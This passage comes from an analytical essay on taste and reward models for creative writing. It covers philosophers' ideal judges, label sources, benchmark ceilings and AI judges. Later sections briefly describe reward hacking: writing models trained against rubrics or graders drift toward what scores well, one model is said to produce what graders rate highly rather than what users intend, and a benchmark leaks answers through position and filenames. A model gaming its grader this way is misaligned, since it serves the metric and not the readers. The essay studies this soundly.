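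One reply is that idealization remains a useful guide if people take it in small steps, with each improved self approving the next. A tired listener can reasonably leave a decision until she has slept. Once rested, she may decide to hear both recordings again, and then to ask a friend who knows the repertoire. People can see that these are improvements without a complete theory of the ideal listener. Defenders of this approach accept that it becomes less useful once it has fixed the obvious problems, and that even an early step can favor one of a person's conflicting desires over another.

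A series of small steps can also end somewhere the person who started would reject. Ana might approve of the listener she will be next month, that listener might approve of the next, and so on for ten years, until the last of them despises waltzes. Each approval covers only one step. It would help to let the original Ana look ahead from time to time and refuse to go on, although she would be refusing with an untrained ear.

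How much people should risk on this process depends partly on how settled their tastes are. A teenager who hardly knows what she likes has little to lose, but someone who has loved punk for thirty years could lose something she cares about. The argument that she would be glad afterwards is weaker when the process might have made almost anyone glad.

### Doing without ideal judges

For Kant, someone who calls a poem beautiful demands everyone's agreement but cannot prove that it is beautiful. As Riggle explains, Kant held that this demand presupposes a "common sense", an ideal way of responding that everyone ought to share. It doesn't follow that she should accept the verdict of whoever seems closest to the ideal. Kant describes a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful and won't let the public or his friends talk him out of it. He later changes his mind of his own accord, when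 practice has sharpened his judgment.

On Kant's view, critics can give a reader a reason to look again, but she has to reach the verdict herself. A reader who just adopted a reward model's score wouldn't be making a judgment of taste. Riggle thinks Kant's ideal is much the same as the one Levinson took from Hume, since someone who wants to speak for everybody has to acquire the sensibility everybody should have. Perhaps the two ideals are much the same as things to aim for. But two readers of the sisters' story can each demand that the other agree, and Kant gives no way to tell which of them is entitled to demand it.

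Relativists give up the demand. In their view, "A is the better ending" can be true by one reader's taste and false by another's, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. Some explain why taste is special by saying that judgments of taste rest on the judge's own experience, but Kölbel (2020) questions this because many ordinary empirical judgments do too. He also thinks the argument for relativism is much less clear-cut for morals than for taste.

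A relativist can still say that someone has made a mistake by that person's own standards, for instance by overlooking a line the person would have loved. The relativist can also treat some questions as more open to expertise than others. But she can't say that an expert's verdict binds people whose own standards give it no weight. A man who wants to learn what wine experts admire has a reason to follow their advice when he buys a bottle. His neighbor, who wants something sweet to drink with dessert, may have no such reason. A model recommending wine to both would need information about what each one wants from it.

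## Whose verdicts the training labels record

A developer with no opinion about ideal observers still needs labels to train a reward model, and each label records what particular people decided in particular conditions. If a thousand ordinary readers label the two endings of the sisters' story, the model learns to favor B, the tearful reconciliation. If a prize jury labels them, it may learn to favor A, which leaves the quarrel open. Either way, the developer has chosen a standard, even if price was the only reason for choosing those labels.

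### Four kinds of label

Labels for creative work mostly come from paid raters, community votes, expert selections and gatekeepers' decisions. The table compares these sources with the conditions that Hume and Firth set for a good judge.

| Label | Conditions it tends to meet | Conditions it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rating | Disinterestedness: the rater usually has no tie to either author | Practice, unless the developer hires experts |
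| Community vote | The intended audience's point of view | Comparison: a voter needn't have read the competing texts |
| Expert selection | Practice and comparison | Freedom from prejudice, if the judges know the entrants |
| Gatekeeper's decision | Practice | Disinterestedness: a publisher wants its own firm to make money |

Developers have the most control over paid ratings. For the creative-writing data in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how reward models reason, three annotators assessed both texts in each pair, and a language model merged their comments. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on storytelling models, screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories and explained their choices. Screenwriters have practice with stories but may still lack delicacy of taste.

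Votes cost less to collect and are far more numerous, but they also reflect who happened to be online, not just how good a story is. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which stories on a Reddit forum would get the most upvotes. A model given only each story's posting time and its place in the thread did better than one trained on the stories themselves.

Expert selections can depend on very few people. A single columnist chose the winners of the Style Invitational, a humor contest, so the labels may record one person's temperament. Experts may also be judging something other than the text. Spangher and colleagues compared 36 sketches that aired on *Saturday Night Live* with 36 that the show cut after dress rehearsal, and none of their models could predict from the scripts which had aired. The tiny sample may partly explain this result, but performance and running time presumably also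 affected which sketches aired.

Different labels for the same works can be predicted by different features. Spangher and colleagues measured how well each of 171 features predicted expert selection and citations for 2,202 academic papers that had both labels. The two rankings of features correlated at only 0.47.

### Programs, written criteria and examples

The same team asked how much of a preference people could write down. Their dataset of 317 million judgments, CreativePreferences, came out in October 2026 and has 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. The researchers used only choices that people had already made, rather than hiring raters. Most of the judgments come from engagement with news outlets' tweets (219 million) and votes on jokes (76 million). Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes.

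For each task, the researchers compared three models. The simplest used only computer programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or measure how a story is paragraphed. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied to each text. For stories, these included whether the rhythm works when read aloud and whether small tensions make readers want to continue. The third was also trained on the texts themselves, so it could learn patterns that nobody had described.

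They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5. On story upvotes, programs reached 0.609, written criteria raised this to 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was therefore

(0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but no written criteria capture. Here is one task from each field:

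| What the models predicted | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Share captured by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Most-read BBC articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
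| Which public comments a US agency answers | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

Tasks vary within a field, but on average, written criteria failed to account for about 39% of the predictable preference in fiction and in academic peer review, compared with 11% to 15% in the other fields.

Humor belongs with the 11% to 15% group. The paper's introduction is inconsistent, first listing humor with fiction and peer review among the less articulable fields and then calling it highly articulable. The full results support calling it highly articulable. Across the humor tasks, criteria captured a median of 85% of the predictable preference, and programs only 30%. A language model can apply a criterion such as misdirection, one of the strongest for jokes, but writing a program to detect misdirection is much harder.

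### How firm the gaps are

The criteria might look weak only because the researchers hadn't thought of enough of them. To estimate what they had missed, they used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species remain unseen:

value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ/(1 − μ)

G is the gain in AUC from the last round of searching, and μ is the estimated chance that the next criterion proposed will be new. If μ is one half, all the undiscovered criteria together would add at most G to the AUC. This assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first, and the researchers add an allowance for exceptions. They tested the formula by pretending to stop the search earlier, at 30 different points, and it held every time. For story upvotes, going from 8 to 144 criteria raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668.

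The gap could also be too large because the full model had learned something irrelevant. Correcting for 70 suspect features lowered its AUC on stories from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the ceiling for written criteria. But the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three of the 13 corrected tasks: story upvotes, citations and one set of comments on regulations. The researchers consider the correction too harsh, since a longer story may also be better. Even so, the gap is much better established for those three tasks than for the rest. Even for stories, accounting for posting time and position cut the gap in AUC from 0.097 to 0.037.

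Much of what the criteria missed could be put into words. A language model described each story in 60 words without knowing how people had voted, and a model trained only on these descriptions kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. Popular stories more often had a comic twist, for example. General rules therefore did worse than descriptions of particular stories, roughly as Kant would have expected.

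Spangher and colleagues offer tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't state, only as a possible explanation for the gap. They reached it by ruling out other explanations, and they may have missed some. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a language model did all the scoring, so a good editor with a better rubric might close part of the gap.

### More judges, fewer stated reasons

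The preferences behind community votes were the hardest to put into words, and those behind expert selections the easiest. The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for votes, 0.044 for gatekeepers' decisions and 0.022 for expert selections, so the main difference is between expert selections and the other two. For academic papers, written criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference when the label was selection as a featured presentation, 61% when it was acceptance and 58% when it was citations.

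One possible reason is that juries, unlike voters, may have to defend their choices. But a small gap can also mean that no model learned much. There was no gap for an annual list of the best very short fiction, and the best model for that list had an AUC of only about 0.6.

Gaps also grew with the number of people behind each judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). The researchers connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, norms that a group shares and keeps changing, so nobody can write them down permanently. The correlation is modest, though, and largely reflects differences between kinds of label, since one person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and hundreds of people vote on a joke. It doesn't establish that adding voters to the same contest would make their preference harder to state.

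A large group may also contain smaller groups with different standards. When the researchers combined moderators' decisions from four Reddit forums about books and long-form stories, written criteria predicted post removals with an AUC of 0.606. When fitted to the books forum alone, the same criteria reached 0.837. Some of what had seemed impossible to express in written criteria was therefore disagreement between forums. But on eight other tasks, fitting separate models to subfields didn't close the gap.

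### What happens when a model aims at the rubric

Developers often train models on written criteria, or rubrics, because rubrics are easy to inspect and change. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it, and Spangher and colleagues found something similar. They had three language models write stories under six kinds of instruction, then added human stories written for the same prompts. The criteria-based model and the full model each ranked all the stories.

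The full model's top-ranked option averaged about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, while the criteria-based top option averaged only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. A random pick would average the 50th in either. Choosing by the criteria therefore did worse on the unwritten preference than choosing by the full model did on the written one.

For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model favored a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full model favored a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria-based model gave more weight to escalation, payoff and dialogue, and the full model to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

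A writing model trained on such a rubric would probably drift toward escalating scenes with neat payoffs. The researchers didn't train one or ask people which generated stories they preferred, but they did check the two models against votes on human stories. When the models picked different stories for the same prompt, the voters' favorite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the other model's. So rubric training would probably lose some of what these voters like. That would make the stories worse only if the voters were right to like it, so a developer who distrusts the voters might prefer a rubric.

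### Experts and ordinary readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same pairs of texts to two groups of judges to find out how much the choice of judge matters. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs, nearly all with or studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

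The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose the better-written passage in each pair without knowing where either came from. No writer judged their own work. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI passage, converted from the study's odds ratios, and each group's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

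| Readers | Chose AI, instructions only | Chose AI, fine-tuned | Kappa, instructions only | Kappa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 27% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| General readers | 57% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A reward model trained on the writers' labels would therefore have learned to prefer the human passages to the unmodified models' work, while one trained on the general readers' labels would have learned the opposite. These were 2024 models, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI writes now, and the disagreement between the two groups of readers is the more lasting finding.

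*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the writers with 131 general readers and found that the two groups also gave different reasons. The general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organization, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

Some evidence suggests that the writers were better judges. An AI-detection program flagged 97% of the passages produced from instructions alone. The higher its confidence that a passage was AI-generated, the less the writers tended to like the passage. Its confidence made little difference to how much the general readers liked it. Clichés explained part of this pattern. Like the key at the bottom of Hume's barrel, the program's results are independent evidence that the writers were responding to something real, but they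 don't show that the clichés were a fault.

The writers' greater agreement is ambiguous too, since it might come from delicacy and practice or from years in similar workshops. All of them lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35. But they preferred the fine-tuned AI's prose to one another's, so they weren't simply being loyal to one another.

Many of the writers were upset to learn what they had chosen. In interviews with 21 of them, Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that many had lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing, and some now located its value in the writer's process and intentions. Firth's observer would know who wrote a passage, so authorship could legitimately affect its reaction, but the writers' original labels recorded no such consideration.

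Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that such disagreements reflect different tastes. They combined five earlier datasets, totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and recorded which features the model relied on.

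The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly ordinary readers, gave more weight to readability and sentence structure. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and shifts in feeling. Preference for AI stories ranged from 58% among business students to 2% among critics and writers in one of the expert datasets. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the business students compared a small model with average writers, while the critics and writers compared larger models with *The New Yorker*. Most datasets had only one kind of reader, so the clusters may partly reflect the stories each group read.

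Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their evidence fits that view, but Hume would have predicted the same two clusters, since he thought unpracticed readers notice only the most obvious qualities. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to help general readers notice what the writers noticed, then check whether their preferences changed. Until then, there is more reason to trust an expert's label where the ordinary reader overlooked something, but the studies give no reason to prefer it where both saw the same thing and liked it differently.

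### Buying expert taste

AI companies are paying for expert labels anyway. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (August 2026) reports that Surge, which supplies training data to leading laboratories, has poets and other published writers compare and comment on AI-generated work. The startup Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect expert judgments, starting with design. Contra, a hiring platform with more than 1.7 million creative professionals, now connects them with AI developers. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says those at the top of their fields can earn about $50 to $250 an hour. The general readers in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues got about $15.

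Some companies get labels from people they already work with. The design-software company Figma collects examples that its own designers consider "great" or "good". Krea, which makes image and video generators, gets feedback from the architecture firm Henning Larsen and gives the firm an image generator trained on architecture in return. The judges in both cases are experienced, but their labels will also reflect a house style. Such labels may suit Figma's customers or Henning Larsen's architects, but they are a weaker basis for telling everyone else which design is better.

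Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, thinks models with taste are inevitable. Huffman doubts that anyone can give a model taste, and says his company offers working professionals' opinions about which output is better. Developers can use those opinions as labels whoever is right, so the disagreement makes little difference to what a reward model learns.

Nick Heiner, who runs Surge's work on training environments, told Fast Company that besides the experts' taste, the data includes "the taste of the data production lead" and of the people managing the experts. They decide whom to hire, what instructions to give and whose choices count for more. A company can also have experts review one another's work and demote those who review badly, but somebody first has to recognize a bad review. If a bad review means one the manager disagrees with, the company is selecting experts who share the manager's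 taste.

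## How closely models match the verdicts they are tested on

Developers usually test a finished reward model on labelled pairs kept out of training. Its pairwise accuracy is how often it picks the preferred item. On some tests, the highest possible accuracy is only 70%.

### The highest possible score

Take the thousand readers again, 700 of whom prefer ending B, where the two sisters make up in tears. If we test a model against one reader drawn at random, a model that always picks B matches that reader 70% of the time, and no other strategy does better. Two readers drawn at random both prefer B 49% of the time and both prefer A 9% of the time, so they agree only 58% of the time. If p is the share who prefer B:

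best possible match with one reader = max(p, 1 − p)

agreement between two readers = p² + (1 − p)²

The second figure is never larger than the first. So a model can match readers better than they match one another just by predicting which ending is more popular, without detecting anything in the story that the readers missed.

The figures also depend on what the test counts as correct. If the right answer is the majority verdict of all thousand readers, the model scores 100% on this pair and a typical reader scores 70%. If the right answer is the majority verdict of three readers, B wins 78% of the time, so a model that always picks B scores 78%, and a fourth reader would score 61%.

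Real tests contain many pairs, some nearly unanimous and some evenly split, and researchers seldom know p for each one. They can often estimate a, the average rate at which two people agree. That is enough to put limits on the ceiling:

a ≤ best possible match with one person ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested. For example, when a is 58%, the upper limit is 70%.

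Spangher and colleagues call a domain creative when its experts, such as editors, juries or voters, decide what its products are worth. Even though humans set the standard, AI can surpass individual humans at judging these products, because a model can predict a group's verdict better than the group's individual members do. AI could also surpass human writers by the voters' standard if voters came to prefer its stories. But a model can't score higher than the voters as a whole, because every disagreement with their verdict counts as the model's error, even if the voters are wrong.

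### Pairs without obvious mistakes

Models reach high accuracy more easily when one of the two texts contains an error. On the widely used test RewardBench, reward models reach about 95% on the parts where the verdict depends on safety violations, factual mistakes and ignored instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), first released in October 2025, introduced the test WritingPreferenceBench, whose paired texts are meant to differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect.

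Two writing instructors planned prompts in 51 categories, including poems, eulogies and marketing emails, and 20 language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious errors. Eleven raters, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours, practicing on 50 agreed examples and discussing their disagreements. They then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 1 meant formulaic, 2 competent but predictable, and 3 creative enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the test if at least two of three raters preferred the same text, the scores were at least a point apart, and the lengths were not too different. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

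Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 general-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The abstract reports 81.8% for generative reward models, but only one of the three reached that score, and only in English.

| Reward model | Writes reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
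| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Averaged over both languages, the three generative models scored 64.6%, which is better than 52.7% but by a much smaller margin than the abstract suggests. Writing out reasons can't fully explain the top model's success, because another model of the same size that also writes reasons did 25 points worse in English. Among the general-purpose judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the rest.

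The low average for scalar models also needs careful interpretation. RM-Mistral-7B judged 62.6% of 1,200 English pairs correctly, which is far above chance. AceMath was built to judge mathematics, so its failure on poems is unsurprising. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are almost identical, with the same score in seven of eight genres and the same average. Two unrelated models would be very unlikely to produce such similar results, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

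*Beyond Correctness* emphasizes large swings between genres, such as AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry against 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has about 11 pairs, although the paper states that each has at least 20. AceMath would then have got 2 of 11 right. Random guessing would score that low or lower about one time in thirty, and the results include 336 genre scores, so a few this low are not surprising.

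The result for English scripts is harder to dismiss than those for other genres. There seem to be 23 pairs of these scripts, and 13 of the 14 general-purpose judges picked the raters' favorite less than half the time. Three of them did so for only 4 of the 23 pairs. But two of the scalar reward models picked the raters' favorite 78% and 65% of the time on the same scripts. The general-purpose judges may have shared a preference that the raters didn't have.

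The pairs were not fully matched for length. In English, preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. It would have been useful to compare the models with a rule that always picks the longer text, and with a new human rater. Without a human score, it is hard to say how far 81.8% is from the ceiling. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) has since reused 263 of the pairs, so two tests now use the judgments of the same few trained raters as their standard.

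### Stories judged by screenwriters

The models in that test all date from 2025 or earlier. *Rewarding Creativity*, from January 2026, allows a cleaner comparison of scalar and generative reward models because it trains both kinds from the same starting models.

The researchers had more than 4,000 pairs of stories with screenwriters' choices but no explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated each pair twice, once in each order, and wrote reasons and a verdict each time. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and trained their model to imitate the reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the labels on other pairs.

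On 500 new pairs, the largest generative model matched the screenwriters' verdicts 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model of the same size, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the generative model's lead over Claude is less certain than its lead over the scalar model, which is clear. Unlike the scalar model, the generative model was also trained on Gemini's explanations, so its advantage may come partly from those explanations.

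### Research proposals

Scientists use "taste" to mean a sense of which projects are worth doing before anyone knows how they will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share the taste of AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. They scored alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of the two people in the other pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards it matched 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs closer. For preferences held with strong confidence, the figure after discussion was 68%.

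For the final test, Baig and colleagues took pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, then dropped some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times. That left 92 pairs.

Human performance was hard to estimate because often only the researcher who supplied the label had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal separately, from people who hadn't discussed it with that researcher, and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one. This preference matched the label on 77% of 85 pairs, excluding seven ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, it matched 83% of the time. Dropping a different selection of pairs could have moved the 77% to anywhere between 70% and 82%.

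The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was swapped. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

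A model could score higher than the human figure of 77%. If the labels were typical of researchers' opinions, the limits given earlier would put the best possible score between 77% and 87%. But one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could raise its score by learning that person's preferences without becoming a better judge of research. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of past choices, the models often just checked which techniques particular researchers liked.

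General ability doesn't seem to make a model agree with these researchers. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, one of 19 guessing models could easily score that low, so the result doesn't show that a model preferred the proposals the researchers disliked. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what a user wants.

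Judgments of research have an advantage over judgments of poems because we can partly check them against later events. Baig and colleagues cite other studies that compare such judgments with citations, publication or the results of experiments. In their own transcripts, about 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, which an experiment could settle. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment would settle. The closest thing to a later check for the sisters' story is the test of time, which mostly supplies more verdicts.

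### Passing the test without looking

A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to taste. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, audited the first version of their test, TasteBench. It has 250 pairs of visual works, brand designs, books and technical designs, and three experts judged every pair.

The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "A" would get that score. Filenames also revealed answers, and a rule that looked for a telltale word in them scored 91.2%. Both faults are easy to fix. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the sides in 107 of the pairs, the score for always answering "A" fell from 91.6% to 49.5%.

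The remaining fault was that most pairs were too easy. The experts agreed about every pair of brands, books and technical designs, and all five AI models scored 100% on them even with the sides shuffled. The models' scores differed only on the visual works, where they ranged from 84% to 91%. Wu and colleagues sensibly treat a category in which every model scores 100% as unmeasured. The easy pairs resemble Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby, where answering correctly doesn't show delicate taste.

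WritingPreferenceBench and TASTE left out pairs whose scores were close. This makes the labels more reliable and raises the highest level of agreement a model could reach, but a reward model choosing between two drafts by the same writing model will mostly face close pairs. We can't infer how it would handle those from a high score on the easier ones.

### When AI judges agree

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use AI judges instead, and may trust a verdict more if several judges agree on it. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, found that the verdict can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They showed four AI judges pairs of critiques, one by a person and one by a model, of photographs from a Reddit forum where people ask for criticism, and asked which critique would be more useful to the photographer. The table gives the share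 of 100 pairs in which each judge chose the model's critique, for three of the models that wrote critiques.

| Judge | InternVL3-8B (small) | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 84% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 79% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 67% | 85% |

All four judges favored the strongest models' critiques over the human ones, but they disagreed completely about the small model. They agreed much more when rating, on a five-point scale, how similar two critiques were in substance. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86, and any two judges were within one point of each other for 98% of pairs of critiques. Ghiasvand and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is "one of preference, not of perception". They may be right, but judges who agree that two critiques are mostly different could still have understood each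 one differently. No human chose the more useful critique in this comparison, so the study can't show which judge had the better taste.

*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in AI judges, includes a similar case in which someone asks a model what it would paint on its first day as an artist. Answer A suggests a sunrise, a landscape or something symbolic. Answer B imagines an unbroken stream of color so joyful that the painter's heart would fly out of her chest. Of 21 AI judges, 19 called B more creative and none called A more creative, but 8 still preferred A overall. All seven human raters found B more creative, and the five who expressed an overall preference chose it. The public dataset that supplied the pair labels A as preferred, so a test using that label would mark 13 AI judges and all five of those raters wrong.

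Other studies find plenty of agreement. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had 28 versions of vision models rank the music videos of 14 K-pop girl groups with the sound off, and six versions of audio models rank the groups' songs. Converted from the study's own measure, the average rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 for the videos, depending on the group, and from about −0.04 to 0.31 for the songs. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.)

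Wang and colleagues collected no human judgments of quality, so this doesn't show that the vision models have better taste than the audio models. They did compare the models' rankings of three groups' videos with YouTube views about a week after release. Videos that the models ranked higher tended to have more views, but the link was statistically significant only for Aespa. Views also depend on promotion and the group's existing fame.

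Agreement is good evidence only if the judges reached their verdicts independently. Suppose five judges each match the right standard 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them matches it 68% of the time. If they are copies of one another, they always agree, but the majority still matches it only 60% of the time. The 28 vision models came from just five families, and many differed only in size or in whether they reasoned before answering.

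Models from different companies can also share a bias. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI judge systematically favored AI-written stories over human ones, unlike the human raters, although it was not told who had written them. Two judges with this bias would tend to agree whenever they compared a person's story with a model's. New judges can learn such a bias from their training data. *Rewarding Creativity* expanded its training data with story pairs that had no human label, keeping only those where several leading models all chose the same story, whichever order the two were shown in. This removes inconsistent verdicts but keeps any mistake that all the models make.

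An AI verdict is hard to interpret when it is the only standard. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six image generators design posters, packaging and other items from briefs based on award-winning works. One AI judge scored both the new designs and the originals. Only a generator called ArtArk outscored the award winners on average, and the benchmark's code is hosted in an online account named ArtArk-AI. The judge rated all six generators below the winners for originality, so it wasn't scoring on polish alone. But we can't know from the scores alone whether the award juries would have ranked ArtArk's designs first.

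### Training against the score

A test on fixed pairs measures how well a reward model chooses between existing texts. In training, the writing model keeps changing its texts to raise the score the reward model gives them, so accuracy on the fixed pairs may be a poor guide to how training turns out.

One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps. In the earlier example, readers split 70 to 30 in favor of ending B, and a well-fitted reward model puts B ahead by 0.85. A reward model that doubles every score ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy is identical. But with the weight on the drift penalty set to 1, training that reaches its optimum on the doubled scores would produce ending B about 84% of the time instead of 70%.

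Errors in the scores matter more, though even an inaccurate reward model can be useful. Suppose a story's score is the sum of how much readers like it and an unrelated error, and that both follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. The reward model then ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If it picks the top-scoring story out of twenty, on average half of that story's lead over the average score comes from readers' liking and half from error. Picking from a hundred stories would increase both halves, so readers would tend to like the chosen story more.

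This depends on the kinds of errors staying the same. A reward model might learn from pairs like the sisters' story that readers enjoy tearful reconciliations. If no story in the test has the sisters weeping in every chapter, the test can't show that the score would keep rising with more weeping. Reinforcement learning would push the writing model toward such stories, though readers who enjoyed one tearful scene would probably not want one in every chapter.

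There is some evidence that AI judges do worse on machine-written texts, which a reward model has to score during training. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, AI judges agreed with human ratings of creativity and emotion considerably less when models had written the texts than when people had, but agreed more on fluency. A writing model trained on such judges' scores might well become more fluent without becoming more moving. Length can also sway AI judges. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked the models for critiques of 30 to 60 words instead of 50 to 150, every judge chose the models' critiques less often, by 6 to 19 points.

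In *Rewarding Creativity*, by contrast, better accuracy on fixed pairs did carry over into stories that people preferred. The researchers trained a writing model against their generative reward model. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time and the original model's 17.5% of the time, with the rest ties. The trained model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 59.1% to 25.4%, and won 62.7% of comparisons against a writing model trained in the same way on the scalar reward model's scores.

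The result is encouraging, but those comparisons don't show what would have happened with much longer training. Users' experience with newer models suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. The commentator Mowshowitz, giving an impression rather than a measurement, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

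A developer can measure the problem by asking new readers to compare stories from the partly trained writing model, then checking how often the reward model picks their favorites. If its accuracy was 68% before training and is now close to 50%, its scores now barely predict which of the new stories readers prefer, and the developer needs new labels before training further.

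## Combining the verdicts of people who differ

Fresh labels show a developer what readers prefer now, but a reward model must still combine those labels into one score per story, even if the readers want different things.

Of the 1,000 readers in the running example, 700 preferred ending B, in which the two sisters make up in tears. Suppose 750 of the readers like warm stories and 250 like austere ones:

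| Readers | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 750 who like warm stories | 75 | 675 |
| 250 who like austere stories | 225 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

A reward model trained on all the labels together scores B higher. If the developer then gives everyone B, 700 readers get the ending they prefer. If the developer instead gives each group the ending most of its members prefer, 900 readers (675 + 225) get their preferred ending. The other 100 disagree with most of their group, so to suit them too, the developer would have to choose an ending for each reader separately.

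The total of 700 does not show that the readers fall into two groups. It would also be 700 if 70% of each group preferred B, and in that case sorting the readers would not help.

### One score is a voting rule

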